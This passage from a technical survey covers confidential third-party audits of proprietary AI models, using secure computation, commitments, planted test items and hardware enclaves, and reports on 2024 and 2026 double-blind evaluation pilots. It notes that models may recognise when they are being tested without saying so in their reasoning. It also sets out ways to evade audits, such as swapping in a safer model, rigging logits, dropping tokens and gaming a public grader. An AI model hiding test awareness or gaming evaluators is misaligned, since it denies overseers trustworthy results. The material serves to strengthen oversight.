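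Over a long-distance connection, the accuracy phase took less than 75 seconds, and one private query took 11 seconds on a two-layer image network and 76 seconds on a seven-layer one. Language models would take far longer because Conan computes non-linear steps with Boolean circuits. A single exponential, division or reciprocal square root needs about 3,000 to 11,000 multiplication gates. BERT-Base computes about 2.4 million exponentials for a 128-token prompt, which requires at least 7 billion gates.

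Conan's commitment convinces only the party that holds the key, so customers can't use it to check the product. The accuracy proof doesn't show that the tested model is the one being sold either, because a developer could enter a safer model that is just as accurate.

Closing this gap requires a public commitment that the parties can check inside the secure computation. Lycklama, Viand and colleagues built such a check into a system called Arc, described in *Holding Secrets Accountable* (2024). Recomputing an ordinary hash on shared numbers is slow because hash functions consist largely of non-linear operations on bits, so Arc uses a polynomial instead.

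Suppose the model has three weights, 3, 5 and 2, and the parties calculate modulo 101. The developer treats the weights as coefficients of the polynomial 3*z* + 5*z*² + 2*z*³ and publishes a commitment to it. The commitment is of a special kind that lets the developer prove the polynomial's value at any single point. During the audit, the parties draw a random point, say *z* = 10, and compute the value from the shares that the developer has entered:

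3 × 10 + 5 × 100 + 2 × 1,000 = 2,530, or 5 modulo 101.

The developer must then prove that the committed polynomial has the same value at 10. If it had entered 4 instead of 2 as the last weight, the value would be 86 and the proof would fail. Both parties know *z*, so each can do the calculation on its own shares without sending any messages. Before opening the result, they add a random mask, which the developer has also committed to, so that the value reveals nothing about the weights. Two different polynomials with *n* such coefficients agree at no more than *n* points, and the prime in Arc is so large that a random point is almost never one of them.

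Lycklama and colleagues compared this method with two older ones on a version of BERT with 85 million weights. They used three computing parties on a local network and extrapolated some of the figures.

| Type of commitment | Time added to 5.4 days of private training | Client's storage per prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Polynomial, as in Arc | 11 minutes | 720 bytes |
| SHA-3 hash | 1.1 days | 608 bytes |
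| Separate commitment for each number | 16 weeks | 11 GB |

For a single prediction by this model, the checks in Arc take a few minutes in total. If the time grows in proportion to the number of weights, the checks would take hours for a model with 7 billion weights, and longer with only two parties. But an audit needs to check the weights only once, because the parties can reuse the verified shares for all 500 prompts.

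The client stores a receipt, a set of commitments and signatures that links the prediction to the model and its training data. A client who receives a harmful answer could present the receipt months later and ask for an audit. The developer would then have to enter the same model again. If it enters a different model, Arc identifies the developer as the party at fault, whereas a failed check in SPDZ doesn't show who cheated. The audit begins with a faster protocol that stops if someone cheats but can't identify the cheater. If it stops, the parties repeat the audit with a slower protocol that can, and the commitments ensure that nobody changes their inputs in between.

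Commitments can also protect the developer. South and colleagues suggest publishing a hash of a private test so that others can confirm two models were tested on the same questions. An auditor who did this could not give one company easier prompts than its competitor.

Hardware attestation, in which a chip signs a report of the software it is running, is another way to identify a model.

### Planting questions with known answers

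An auditor can also check the model by hiding test questions among the real ones. In *Fusion* (Dong, Weng and colleagues, 2022), the client mixes several copies of each private query with public samples whose correct answers it already knows, then shuffles everything. It accepts the results only if the model is accurate enough on the public samples and all copies of each private query get the same answer.

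Suppose the auditor enters three copies of each of its 500 prompts and adds 500 public samples, which makes 2,000 items. To falsify the answer to one prompt, the developer has to change all three copies of it and nothing else. A developer that picks three items at random has about a 1 in 2.7 million chance of picking all three copies of one prompt. The audit needs four times as many runs of the model, but each run can use a semi-honest protocol. Dong and colleagues found that Fusion ran 48 times as fast as an earlier protocol with malicious security and used 31 times less communication. Inference with ResNet50, a standard image-recognition network, took 8.7 minutes over a long-distance link and used 10.1 GiB of traffic.

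Fusion can catch a poor model, but a developer under a safety audit would enter a good one that refuses more often. That model would answer ordinary public questions correctly and give consistent answers to every copy of a question, so it would pass. The auditor could plant other questions, such as published safety prompts, and compare the answers with the public product's. This works only if the product answers the same prompt the same way each time and no filter changes its replies.

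Chen and colleagues raise the more serious objection that a developer can pass every check in a scheme like Fusion and still steal the prompts. In some semi-honest protocols, the developer encrypts a Boolean circuit that computes *f*(*x*) − *r*, where *x* comes from the prompt and *r* is a random mask chosen by the auditor. The developer can rig the circuit to always treat *r* as 0, which reveals *f*(*x*). It then calculates the correct answer by ordinary means and adjusts its final share so that the auditor receives that answer, which passes the checks because it is correct.

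*Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (Pal, Zahran and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that plants extra tokens inside each prompt instead of planting whole questions. The user inserts three extra tokens at random positions and sets the attention mechanism so that these tokens and the real prompt don't affect each other. The company running the model can't tell which tokens are extra, because it processes the whole prompt under secure computation. It returns the logits for every position, and the user compares those for the extra tokens with values prepared in advance.

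Logits are very specific to a model. When Pal and colleagues ran the same model under different conditions, rounding changed the logits by a total distance of at most 10.9. After one step of fine-tuning on a single example, the smallest distance was 471. They recommend accepting any distance below a threshold of 15 to 20. Running one pass through Llama-2-7B privately with Sigma was about 15 times faster than the best zero-knowledge proof of the same pass.

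With a 100-token prompt, a company that tries to guess all three positions succeeds about once in 177,000 attempts. But if it leaves out a single token at random, it escapes detection 97% of the time. Skipping one token saves almost no work, so a company that wants to cut its computing bill has little reason to do it, but a developer under audit might have a reason if dropping the token made a dangerous request look harmless.

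The method also assumes that the weights are public and that a trusted party has prepared the list of logits. If the weights were secret, the developer would have to prepare the list itself and prove in zero knowledge that it used the committed model. That is slow, but the developer would have to do it only once, and the auditor could then use the list for every prompt.

### From the test set to other prompts

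Even if the auditor knows that it tested the right model, a score on 500 prompts may not hold for other prompts. In *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) showed that a developer can certify over 99% accuracy on an audit set with a model that scores under 30% on fresh samples from the same distribution. This can happen when the developer knows the audit data before committing to a model. Six of the nine published certification schemes they examined were at least partly vulnerable.

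Most earlier schemes prove that a model *h* passes a check *f* on one particular set of data. Luck and colleagues propose a stronger definition, under which a model should pass only if it has the desired property across the whole distribution from which the data come. Since an auditor can test only a finite sample, the definition allows a small, stated margin of error. They also prove that a simple order of events is enough to meet it:

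1. The developer commits to its model.
2. The auditor draws a fresh random sample.
3. The developer proves in zero knowledge that the committed model passes on that sample.

Suppose the developer wants to show that its model's true error rate is at most *t*. The auditor accepts if the error rate on *n* samples is at most *t* + δ, and can then conclude that the true rate is at most *t* + 2δ. The chance of failing a model whose true rate is at most *t* and the chance of passing one whose true rate is above *t* + 2δ are each at most 2*e*^(−2*n*δ²). Both chances are below 0.1% with 10,000 samples and δ = 0.02, or with 40,000 samples and δ = 0.01.

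With 500 prompts, the same level of confidence requires δ to be about 0.09. To test a claim of 7%, the auditor would have to accept any result up to about 16%, and could conclude only that the true rate is below 25%. This formula gives a larger δ than necessary when failures are rare. If the auditor only wants to estimate the rate, 35 failures in 500 prompts give a standard 95% interval of about 5% to 10%.

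In the three-step procedure, the developer receives the sample, so the auditor needs a new one for each audit. Secure two-party computation could keep the sample hidden and let the auditor reuse it, at least until published scores have revealed too much about it.

Neither approach determines which distribution the auditor should sample from. For an insurance model, the auditor could draw from past claims. But nobody has a representative collection of requests for help with cyberattacks, and attackers don't choose prompts at random; they keep trying until one works. A low average failure rate therefore gives limited reassurance about a determined attacker, however large the sample.

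*Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026) instead certifies how well a model generalises relative to a training set the developer has committed to. The verifier never sees that training set, so it needs separate evidence that the data are authentic.

### What the auditor learns from the output

Secure computation does not limit what the agreed output reveals, so the two sides have to decide how much output the audit needs. The table gives upper limits for 500 answers of 500 tokens each, with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens.

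| Output | Maximum amount of information | What the auditor can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Number of harmful answers | 9 bits | Compare the model with a limit or with another model |
| One mark for each prompt | 500 bits | Find out which topics cause failures |
| Full answers | About 520 KB | Read them, grade them again and look for other problems |
| Logits for every token | 25 billion numbers | Measure how close the model came to a different answer |

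An auditor who wrote prompts to extract information about the weights would get only 9 bits from each count. It could, however, learn the result for one prompt by repeating the test without that prompt. The logits, by contrast, contain more numbers than a 7-billion-weight model has weights.

The risk of publishing full answers is harder to judge. South and colleagues warn that someone could use published outputs to train a copycat model, but they consider the risk smaller for test data. For a model already on sale, 500 answers add little to what any paying customer could collect. An unreleased model has no customers, so its developer has more to protect, especially if auditors test it many times.

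South and colleagues also note that releasing only a score, rather than the full outputs, keeps others from checking for problems the original test was not meant to find. For example, a face-recognition system may have good overall accuracy, but the individual results may show that it works much better on white men than on other people. If the parties release only a score, someone must also inspect the code that calculates it.

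Graders of safety tests lose even more, because they often need to read an answer to know whether it is harmful. Instructions may look dangerous but contain an error that makes them useless, or a model may refuse a request and then give the information anyway. If a second model grades the hidden answers instead, its mistakes distort the score. Suppose it misses 10% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones. If 7% of answers are harmful, the measured rate is about 8%, which is tolerable, but if only 1% are harmful, the measured rate is almost 3%.

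The auditor can estimate these error rates beforehand by testing the grading model on answers from public models. The parties could also agree to reveal a small random sample of answers after the run, or only the flagged ones. A human reviewing about 40 flagged answers could remove the false alarms but would not find the harmful answers the grading model missed.

### What the auditor learns about the model's structure

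Besides the size of each matrix, the auditor has to know the number of layers and the type of each non-linear step, because it runs half of the computation on its own machines. Developers often keep these details secret too. Zero-knowledge proofs don't avoid this problem in practice. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues say that revealing the architecture is one of ZKAudit's two main limitations, and the proofs that South and colleagues use reveal the general design.

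A developer can hide the model's exact dimensions by padding it. If the developer doubles both dimensions of every weight matrix by adding zeros, those matrix products take four times as many multiplications. The developer can also add dummy layers. In most current language models, each layer adds its result to its input, so a layer whose output weights are all zero changes nothing. Padding a 32-layer model to 64 layers doubles the work, and the auditor learns only that the model has at most 64 layers. South and colleagues mention hiding the number of layers as future work, which would make the proofs larger.

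Padding doesn't hide an unusual type of layer, which may be the detail a competitor most wants to know. The developer would have to rely on a confidentiality agreement to protect that detail. Revealing the architecture is less risky than handing over the weights, because anyone who copied the architecture would still have to train a model.

In a mixture-of-experts model such as Mixtral, each token passes through only a few of the model's blocks, and which ones it uses depends on the token. If the parties openly skip the unused blocks, the developer sees which ones each token needed and may be able to infer something about the prompt. The parties can prevent this by running every block for every token, but Mixtral would then use about 47 billion weights per token instead of 13 billion.

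## From 2024: hardware enclaves and the first audits of proprietary models

In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced that two outside groups had tested one of its proprietary models with prompts the company could not read. The tests combined the weights and the prompts inside an enclave, a protected area of a processor, instead of using Beaver triples.

### A computer that neither side controls

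Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* lists three properties of an enclave. Even the operating system cannot read the enclave's memory, nobody can use debugging tools to watch or alter the program inside, and the chip can produce an attestation, a signed report of which code is running.

The chip keeps the enclave's memory private by encrypting it. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains that the chip creates a new key each time an enclave starts and destroys it when the enclave stops, so an operator who copies the memory gets only ciphertext. Attestation relies on secret numbers that the manufacturer burns into each chip. The chip derives a signing key from them, and the manufacturer publishes certificates that let anyone check whether a signature came from a genuine chip.

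In the running case, the developer and the auditor could share an enclave as follows:

1. One of them rents the machine and starts it with software that both have agreed on. That party can switch the machine off but has no other special power over it.
2. As the machine starts, each layer of software computes a hash of the next one before handing over control.
3. The chip signs a report containing these hashes, a public key that the enclave has just created, and a random number from whoever asked for the report. The random number prevents the operator from sending an old report.
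4. Each party checks the signature and compares the hashes with the ones it expects.
5. If they match, the developer sends the weights and the auditor sends the prompts, each over a connection that only this enclave can decrypt.
6. Once both have approved the test code, the enclave runs it, releases the result to the agreed recipient and shuts down.

A matching hash proves which program is running, but the program may still be unsafe. For example, if it allows remote logins, an administrator could change the code after the chip has signed the report. The agreed software must therefore exclude such features.

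The parties also need to know which source code a hash belongs to. Trask and colleagues recommend reproducible builds, so that anyone who compiles the published source code gets an identical file and therefore the same hash. A single outsider who gets a different hash can expose a substitution. This doesn't work for the lowest layers, such as the processor's firmware, because their source code is secret, so both parties have to trust the manufacturer.

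Settings are another weak point. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, warns that a setting outside the hash can change what a program does while the attestation stays the same. (TEE, for trusted execution environment, is another name for an enclave.)

### Code that one side wants to hide

The developer's code for running the model may reveal the model's architecture, and the auditor's scoring code may reveal the auditor's methods, so each side has a reason to keep its code private. But neither side wants to expose its secrets to a program it can't read.

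Even secret code consists of elementary operations from public libraries, such as adding two arrays. Trask and colleagues' solution therefore lets each party black out parts of its code if a checking tool confirms that the hidden parts call only operations on an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave.

This prevents hidden code from leaking the prompts, but not from changing the answers. A developer could use only permitted arithmetic to raise the score of "Sorry" at the start of every reply. The attestation would be valid and the prompts would stay secret, but the auditor would have tested a model that differs from the product.

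### The 2024 pilot

OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds privacy software, first tried the method across two organisations in 2024, with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the test. Both sides used public stand-ins for their secrets. Anthropic supplied GPT-2, a small language model OpenAI published in 2019, and the institute supplied five rows of CAMEL-bio, a biology dataset. The enclave ran on Microsoft's cloud, with an AMD processor and an Nvidia H100 graphics card.

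Each side also uploaded a fake version of its material in the same format. A researcher could write the test code using the fakes, submit it for approval and run it on the real material without seeing that material. OpenMined's software, PySyft, managed these steps.

Agreeing on the test and running it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on one call. Moving the files, running the model and returning the result took 71 seconds of that, about 4%. People spent the rest writing, reading and approving the code. The pilot did not hide the model's architecture. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges that the pilot did not reach its main goal of protecting two organisations' real secrets.

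### The 2026 double-blind evaluations

Both sides in the 2026 pilots had real secrets to protect. The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller commercial models. The first evaluator was the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit. It used prompts that no model had ever processed, taken from the reserve set of AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons. These prompts covered subjects such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and violent crime. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then tested the same model with its own private prompts, which were designed to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore.

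For the AVERI test, the enclave ran in Google's cloud on a machine with an Intel processor and one H100 card with 80 GB of memory. AVERI's staff decrypted the model's answers, then read and graded them. OpenMined reports that Google DeepMind saw neither the prompts nor the answers, and that the evaluators did not see the weights. Outside testers had previously relied on contracts and on Google's promise not to log their prompts, according to Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*.

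Trask and colleagues, who include staff from Google, OpenMined, AVERI and MLCommons, put the enclave's overhead at less than 5%, a figure they took from a 2023 Nvidia article and did not measure in the pilot. Their report also contains no safety scores, so its contribution is to show that two organisations were willing to trust the method with real secrets.

They also disclose three weaknesses in the set-up:

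- Some of Google's code for running the model was proprietary, and rewriting it with public operations would have taken too much work. AVERI therefore could not have all of the code inspected or checked against the approved list. It knew this and went ahead.
- Outsiders can read the source code of the enclave's operating system but can't reproduce the individual builds, because each build uses private signing keys.
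- Google's own services signed and verified the attestation.

The third weakness matters most in combination with the others. In principle, an enclave protects its users unless the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer work together against them. In this pilot, Google was both the cloud provider and the developer under test, and it also vouched for the software. A dishonest developer in the same position might have been able to approve a false report without the manufacturer's help.

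Evaluators have an alternative to this arrangement. *OpenPcc* (2026) describes an open-source system that runs on the same kinds of Intel and Nvidia chips and lets users verify each source of trust separately. The system's checks add less than 10% to the time of a pass through Llama-3 8B, on top of the hardware's overhead.

Trask and colleagues conclude that computing is no longer the main bottleneck, and that legal agreements and code review now take the most effort. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes a gap between the secure audit infrastructure that is possible and what organisations have put in place. Standard contracts and pre-approved test code would help close this gap. The US standards institute NIST is also using OpenMined's software in its work on evaluations, and expects the results to inform voluntary standards.

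### Linking the score to the product

The 2026 pilots could not show customers that the model they were using was the one tested. *Attestable Audits* describes how enclaves could do this. After the test, the enclave signs a record containing the score and hashes of the model and the test, and publishes it in a public log. The developer then serves customers from enclaves too. Before answering, each enclave checks that the hash of its weights matches the record, and stops if it doesn't. Every answer comes with a signed statement that ties it to the prompt, the model and the score.

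The prototype ran Llama-3.1-8B on an ordinary processor in Amazon's cloud, with 500 prompts for each of three benchmarks.

| Set-up | Tokens per second | Price per 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Processor with enclave | 1.84 | $5.80 |
| Same number of processor cores, no enclave | 2.04 | $2.61 |
| Graphics card, no enclave | 202 | $0.12 |

By these figures, the enclave costs about 48 times as much as the graphics card. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 matches the processor without an enclave, so most of the extra cost comes from not using a graphics card, which the Amazon enclave did not support. This slow prototype could still write 500 answers of 500 tokens each in about 38 hours, for $14.50. The most favourable estimate for the same job with Beaver triples and a slightly smaller model was about two days, and nobody has timed such a run.

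To fit the model into the enclave, the researchers compressed its weights to 4 bits each. The compressed model scored 51.4% on a general knowledge test, compared with 58.9% for the full-precision version on the graphics card. An enclave can certify that a compressed model came from a particular original, but not that the two behave alike.

This method works only if the developer serves its customers from enclaves, which some companies now have commercial reasons to do. OpenAI said in November 2026 that it is testing such a service (Miller, 2026, *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*).

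### Access to internal signals

Some evaluators need more than a model's answers. Apollo Research (2026) argues that models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, sometimes without mentioning it in their written reasoning. An evaluator may then need to read the model's activations, or alter them to see how its behaviour changes.

*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a proposal at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, would allow this inside an enclave. A standard interface would give the evaluator analytical signals from inside the model without revealing the weights. A second component would control everything that leaves the enclave and limit how much an evaluator could extract. The proposal includes three ways to deploy the system that divide trust differently among the participants, so a developer can pick one it accepts. Enclave technology is ready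 for use, according to the proposal, but the interface still has to be built and tested.

The control on outgoing data is essential. Llama2-7B produces 4,096 activations per token in each of its 32 layers, so 500 prompts of 128 tokens produce 8.4 billion activations, more than the number of weights in the model. A developer would probably let an evaluator compute on all the activations inside the enclave but export only a short result, such as the number of prompts that a probe for deception flagged.

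Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, has tested a similar design on GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion weights, using eight Nvidia H200 cards. In *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026) report that the enclave added 33–38% to the running time when the evaluator recorded activations, compared with 5–7% for ordinary use. Both work for Tinfoil, the company whose enclaves Pour Demain used.

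The difference arises because the enclave encrypts all traffic between the processor and the graphics cards. Normally the processor sends the instructions for a whole token at once, as a recording that the card replays. The tool that copies activations can't work with a recording, so the processor has to send hundreds of separate instructions. A breakdown for another model shows the effect.

| How the model runs | Without enclave | With enclave | Increase |
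|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded instructions | 0.445 s | 0.494 s | 11.1% |
| Separate instructions | 1.589 s | 2.114 s | 33.1% |
| Separate instructions, copying activations | 1.567 s | 2.168 s | 38.3% |

The table also shows a larger slowdown unrelated to the enclave. Giving up the recording alone makes the model about 3.6 times slower. McCann-Sayles and Verma suggest recording the instructions for every layer except those the evaluator wants to read, which would recover some of the lost speed.

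### An auditor in a box

In another design, called an "auditor in a box", a second language model inside the enclave does the reading for the auditor. Both sides first sign a plan that sets out the inputs, every instruction to the second model and the exact form of the output. In the running case, the second model could read all 500 answers, mark each one as harmful or harmless and release only the total. It takes only slightly longer than usual to run in an enclave, whereas with Beaver triples it would need its own slow and expensive passes.

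An evaluator could use the same box to answer questions about a company's conduct, such as whether it trains on a certain kind of data. While working inside the company, the evaluator could find out which questions matter, write one up as a plan and leave it running in the box. If the box outputs one yes-or-no answer a week, the company knows that at most 52 bits can leave in a year. But the company could feed the box incomplete records, so the evaluator would have to come back regularly to check what goes in.

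Both sides need to be able to inspect the grading model, so the natural choice is one with public weights. But a dishonest developer could then use a copy of the grader to search for a phrase that makes it call any answer harmless, and train its own model to add that phrase to its answers.

The grader will also make mistakes, so the plan needs an appeals procedure. A developer could submit further evidence to the box, which would evaluate it under rules that both sides have signed. A public log of failed appeals would reveal whether a developer kept resubmitting small changes until one worked. The design exists as an open-source prototype, but no developer and auditor have yet reported using it for a safety test.

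### How enclaves fail

Researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets from enclaves, for example by tampering with the machine or measuring side effects such as timing. Manufacturers can fix many of these flaws once they know about them. Gloria Z notes that the hardware's designers were mainly concerned with software attacks, so an attacker with physical access is harder to stop. An auditor should therefore care whether the enclave is in a neutral data centre or the developer's own building.

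Gloria Z thinks the biggest problem is that the chips lack outside scrutiny. Customers can't inspect how a manufacturer designs a chip or stores its keys, and anyone who obtained the certifying keys could forge an attestation for any software without owning a chip. Open chip designs would help, and some commercial products already contain them, but outsiders still can't see how the chips are made.

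Miller describes 2026 breaches at two companies that serve language models from enclaves. One company had left a server in a developer mode that bypassed the protection, and the other had a flaw in the software inside the enclave. The hardware itself did not fail in either case. Miller knows of only one professional audit of the software behind these services, from 2025. This makes the uninspected code in the Gemini pilot more of a concern, because it ran inside the protected area, where the prompts were readable.

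### Enclaves and triples compared

Supporters of enclaves argue that nothing else works at the necessary scale. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), which tested enclaves on Llama2 models with up to 70 billion weights, calls them the only pragmatic way to protect a running language model. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) compares an enclave overhead of less than 7% with about five minutes per token for LLaMA-7B under secure computation. The secure computation figure comes from older systems, and FuseFSS has since cut one pass to 8.9 seconds, not counting the delivery of its keys. But enclaves are still much faster. In TRUCE's tests of Llama2-7B, the enclave added 1% to the running time, while secure computation took 232 times as long as an unprotected run.

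The figures for enclaves also have gaps. Tinfoil (2026) found almost no public measurements for multiple graphics cards working together, which the largest models require, and none for Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips.

The case for triples is that no machine holds both sides' secrets in readable form. Each party runs its half of the protocol on its own computer, with software it can write itself, so it doesn't need a certificate for the other side's software. With authenticated triples, each party can also detect cheating. If a flaw in the developer's processor exposes everything on the machine, the attacker finds only shares of the prompts.

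*Faster Secure Comparisons with Offline Phase for Efficient Private Set Intersection* (2022) adds the practical objection that any program run in an enclave must be free of bugs and side effects that could reveal its data. One party has to write the program to that standard and the other has to verify it, and both tasks get harder as the program grows. The paper's other main objection, that its enclave had only 96 MB of protected memory, is out of date, since the card in the Gemini pilot had 80 GB.

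| | Enclave that runs the whole test | Protocol with Beaver triples |
|---|---|---|
| Who or what must be trusted | The chip manufacturers, the software in the enclave and whoever verifies the attestation | The dealer, or the difficulty of a mathematical problem |
| What happens if that trust fails | Weights and prompts can leak, and someone can forge the result | A party with the recorded messages can recover the other's secrets; a dealer can also help forge the result |
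| Extra time | About 5–7% for ordinary use, 33–38% when recording activations | Hundreds of times slower, plus the delivery of keys |
| Largest language model reported | About 744 billion weights | About 47 billion hidden weights, of which each token uses 13 billion |
| Secrecy of the architecture | Possible, if the auditor accepts code that it can't fully read | The auditor learns the type and size of every layer, unless the developer pads them |
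| Ease of use | Nearly standard software, but both sides must review code and check attestations | A special version of the model for each protocol, and a fast link between the parties |

Triples would not remove the bottleneck that the pilots found, because the parties would still have to sign a legal agreement and agree on exactly what to compute and which output to reveal. They would have less of each other's code to review, but the developer would have to disclose its model's architecture, which could make the legal negotiations harder.

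Neither approach fully avoids the risk that someone records the traffic and decrypts it years later. With an enclave, the prompts and weights cross the network encrypted, so anyone who recorded them and later broke the encryption could read both directly.

### An enclave that only deals triples

The two approaches can also work together, with an enclave as the dealer. Otak, the system for two cloud providers, does this for part of its random material. *Faster Secure Comparisons* argues for keeping the enclave's job this small because a program that only generates random numbers is short enough for experts to check thoroughly, and many different protocols can use it.

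In that paper's version, each party has its own enclave. The two enclaves verify each other's software and agree on a 256-bit seed. Each then generates the same random numbers and gives its owner only the owner's part. The parties use these numbers to find the entries that their two lists have in common. For lists of about a million entries, this takes roughly 37 million sets of random numbers. Each set gives the parties shares of the product of two random numbers, one known to each party. This product is one cross term of a Beaver triple.

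| Who makes the random numbers | Data exchanged | Time at 1 gigabit per second |
|---|---|---|
| Two enclaves with a shared seed | 32 bytes | 0.3 s |
| A trusted dealer | 62 MB | 0.6 s |
| The parties, with homomorphic encryption | 482 MB | 18.1 s |
| The parties, with oblivious transfer | 23.9 GB | 206 s |

These random numbers are only about 14 bits long, so 64-bit triples would take more time and data. The enclaves would still exchange only the seed. In an audit, enclaves could replace the days of key delivery that dominated the earlier estimates, but the online phase would be just as slow.

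Each side would still depend on a chip that the other side holds. A party that broke open its own enclave would learn all the masks and could recover the other's weights or prompts, as it could with a dishonest dealer's help. It may therefore be better to keep both enclaves in a neutral data centre.

The parties would no longer have to trust the other side's model server, graphics driver or operating system. A thief who steals the seed but has none of the protocol's messages gets only random numbers. VIGOR-DFA lacks this protection because its chips can read the inputs. The parties could guard against a flaw in one manufacturer's chips by following Otak and having enclaves from three manufacturers make the keys jointly.

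The parties could also run the two halves of the protocol inside enclaves from different manufacturers. An attacker would then have to break both enclaves to learn a weight or a prompt, but the test would be as slow as any other secure computation. Running an ordinary enclave test on several manufacturers' chips is much faster. *Attestable Audits* suggests this to make results more trustworthy, since each party can choose which attestation to believe. But every enclave then holds all the weights and prompts, so a flaw in any one exposes them all.

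A longer-term option is to design AI chips for this purpose. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes chips that would guarantee to both the developer and the auditor that only the final result of an evaluation leaves the device. Both would still have to trust whoever designs and makes the chips.
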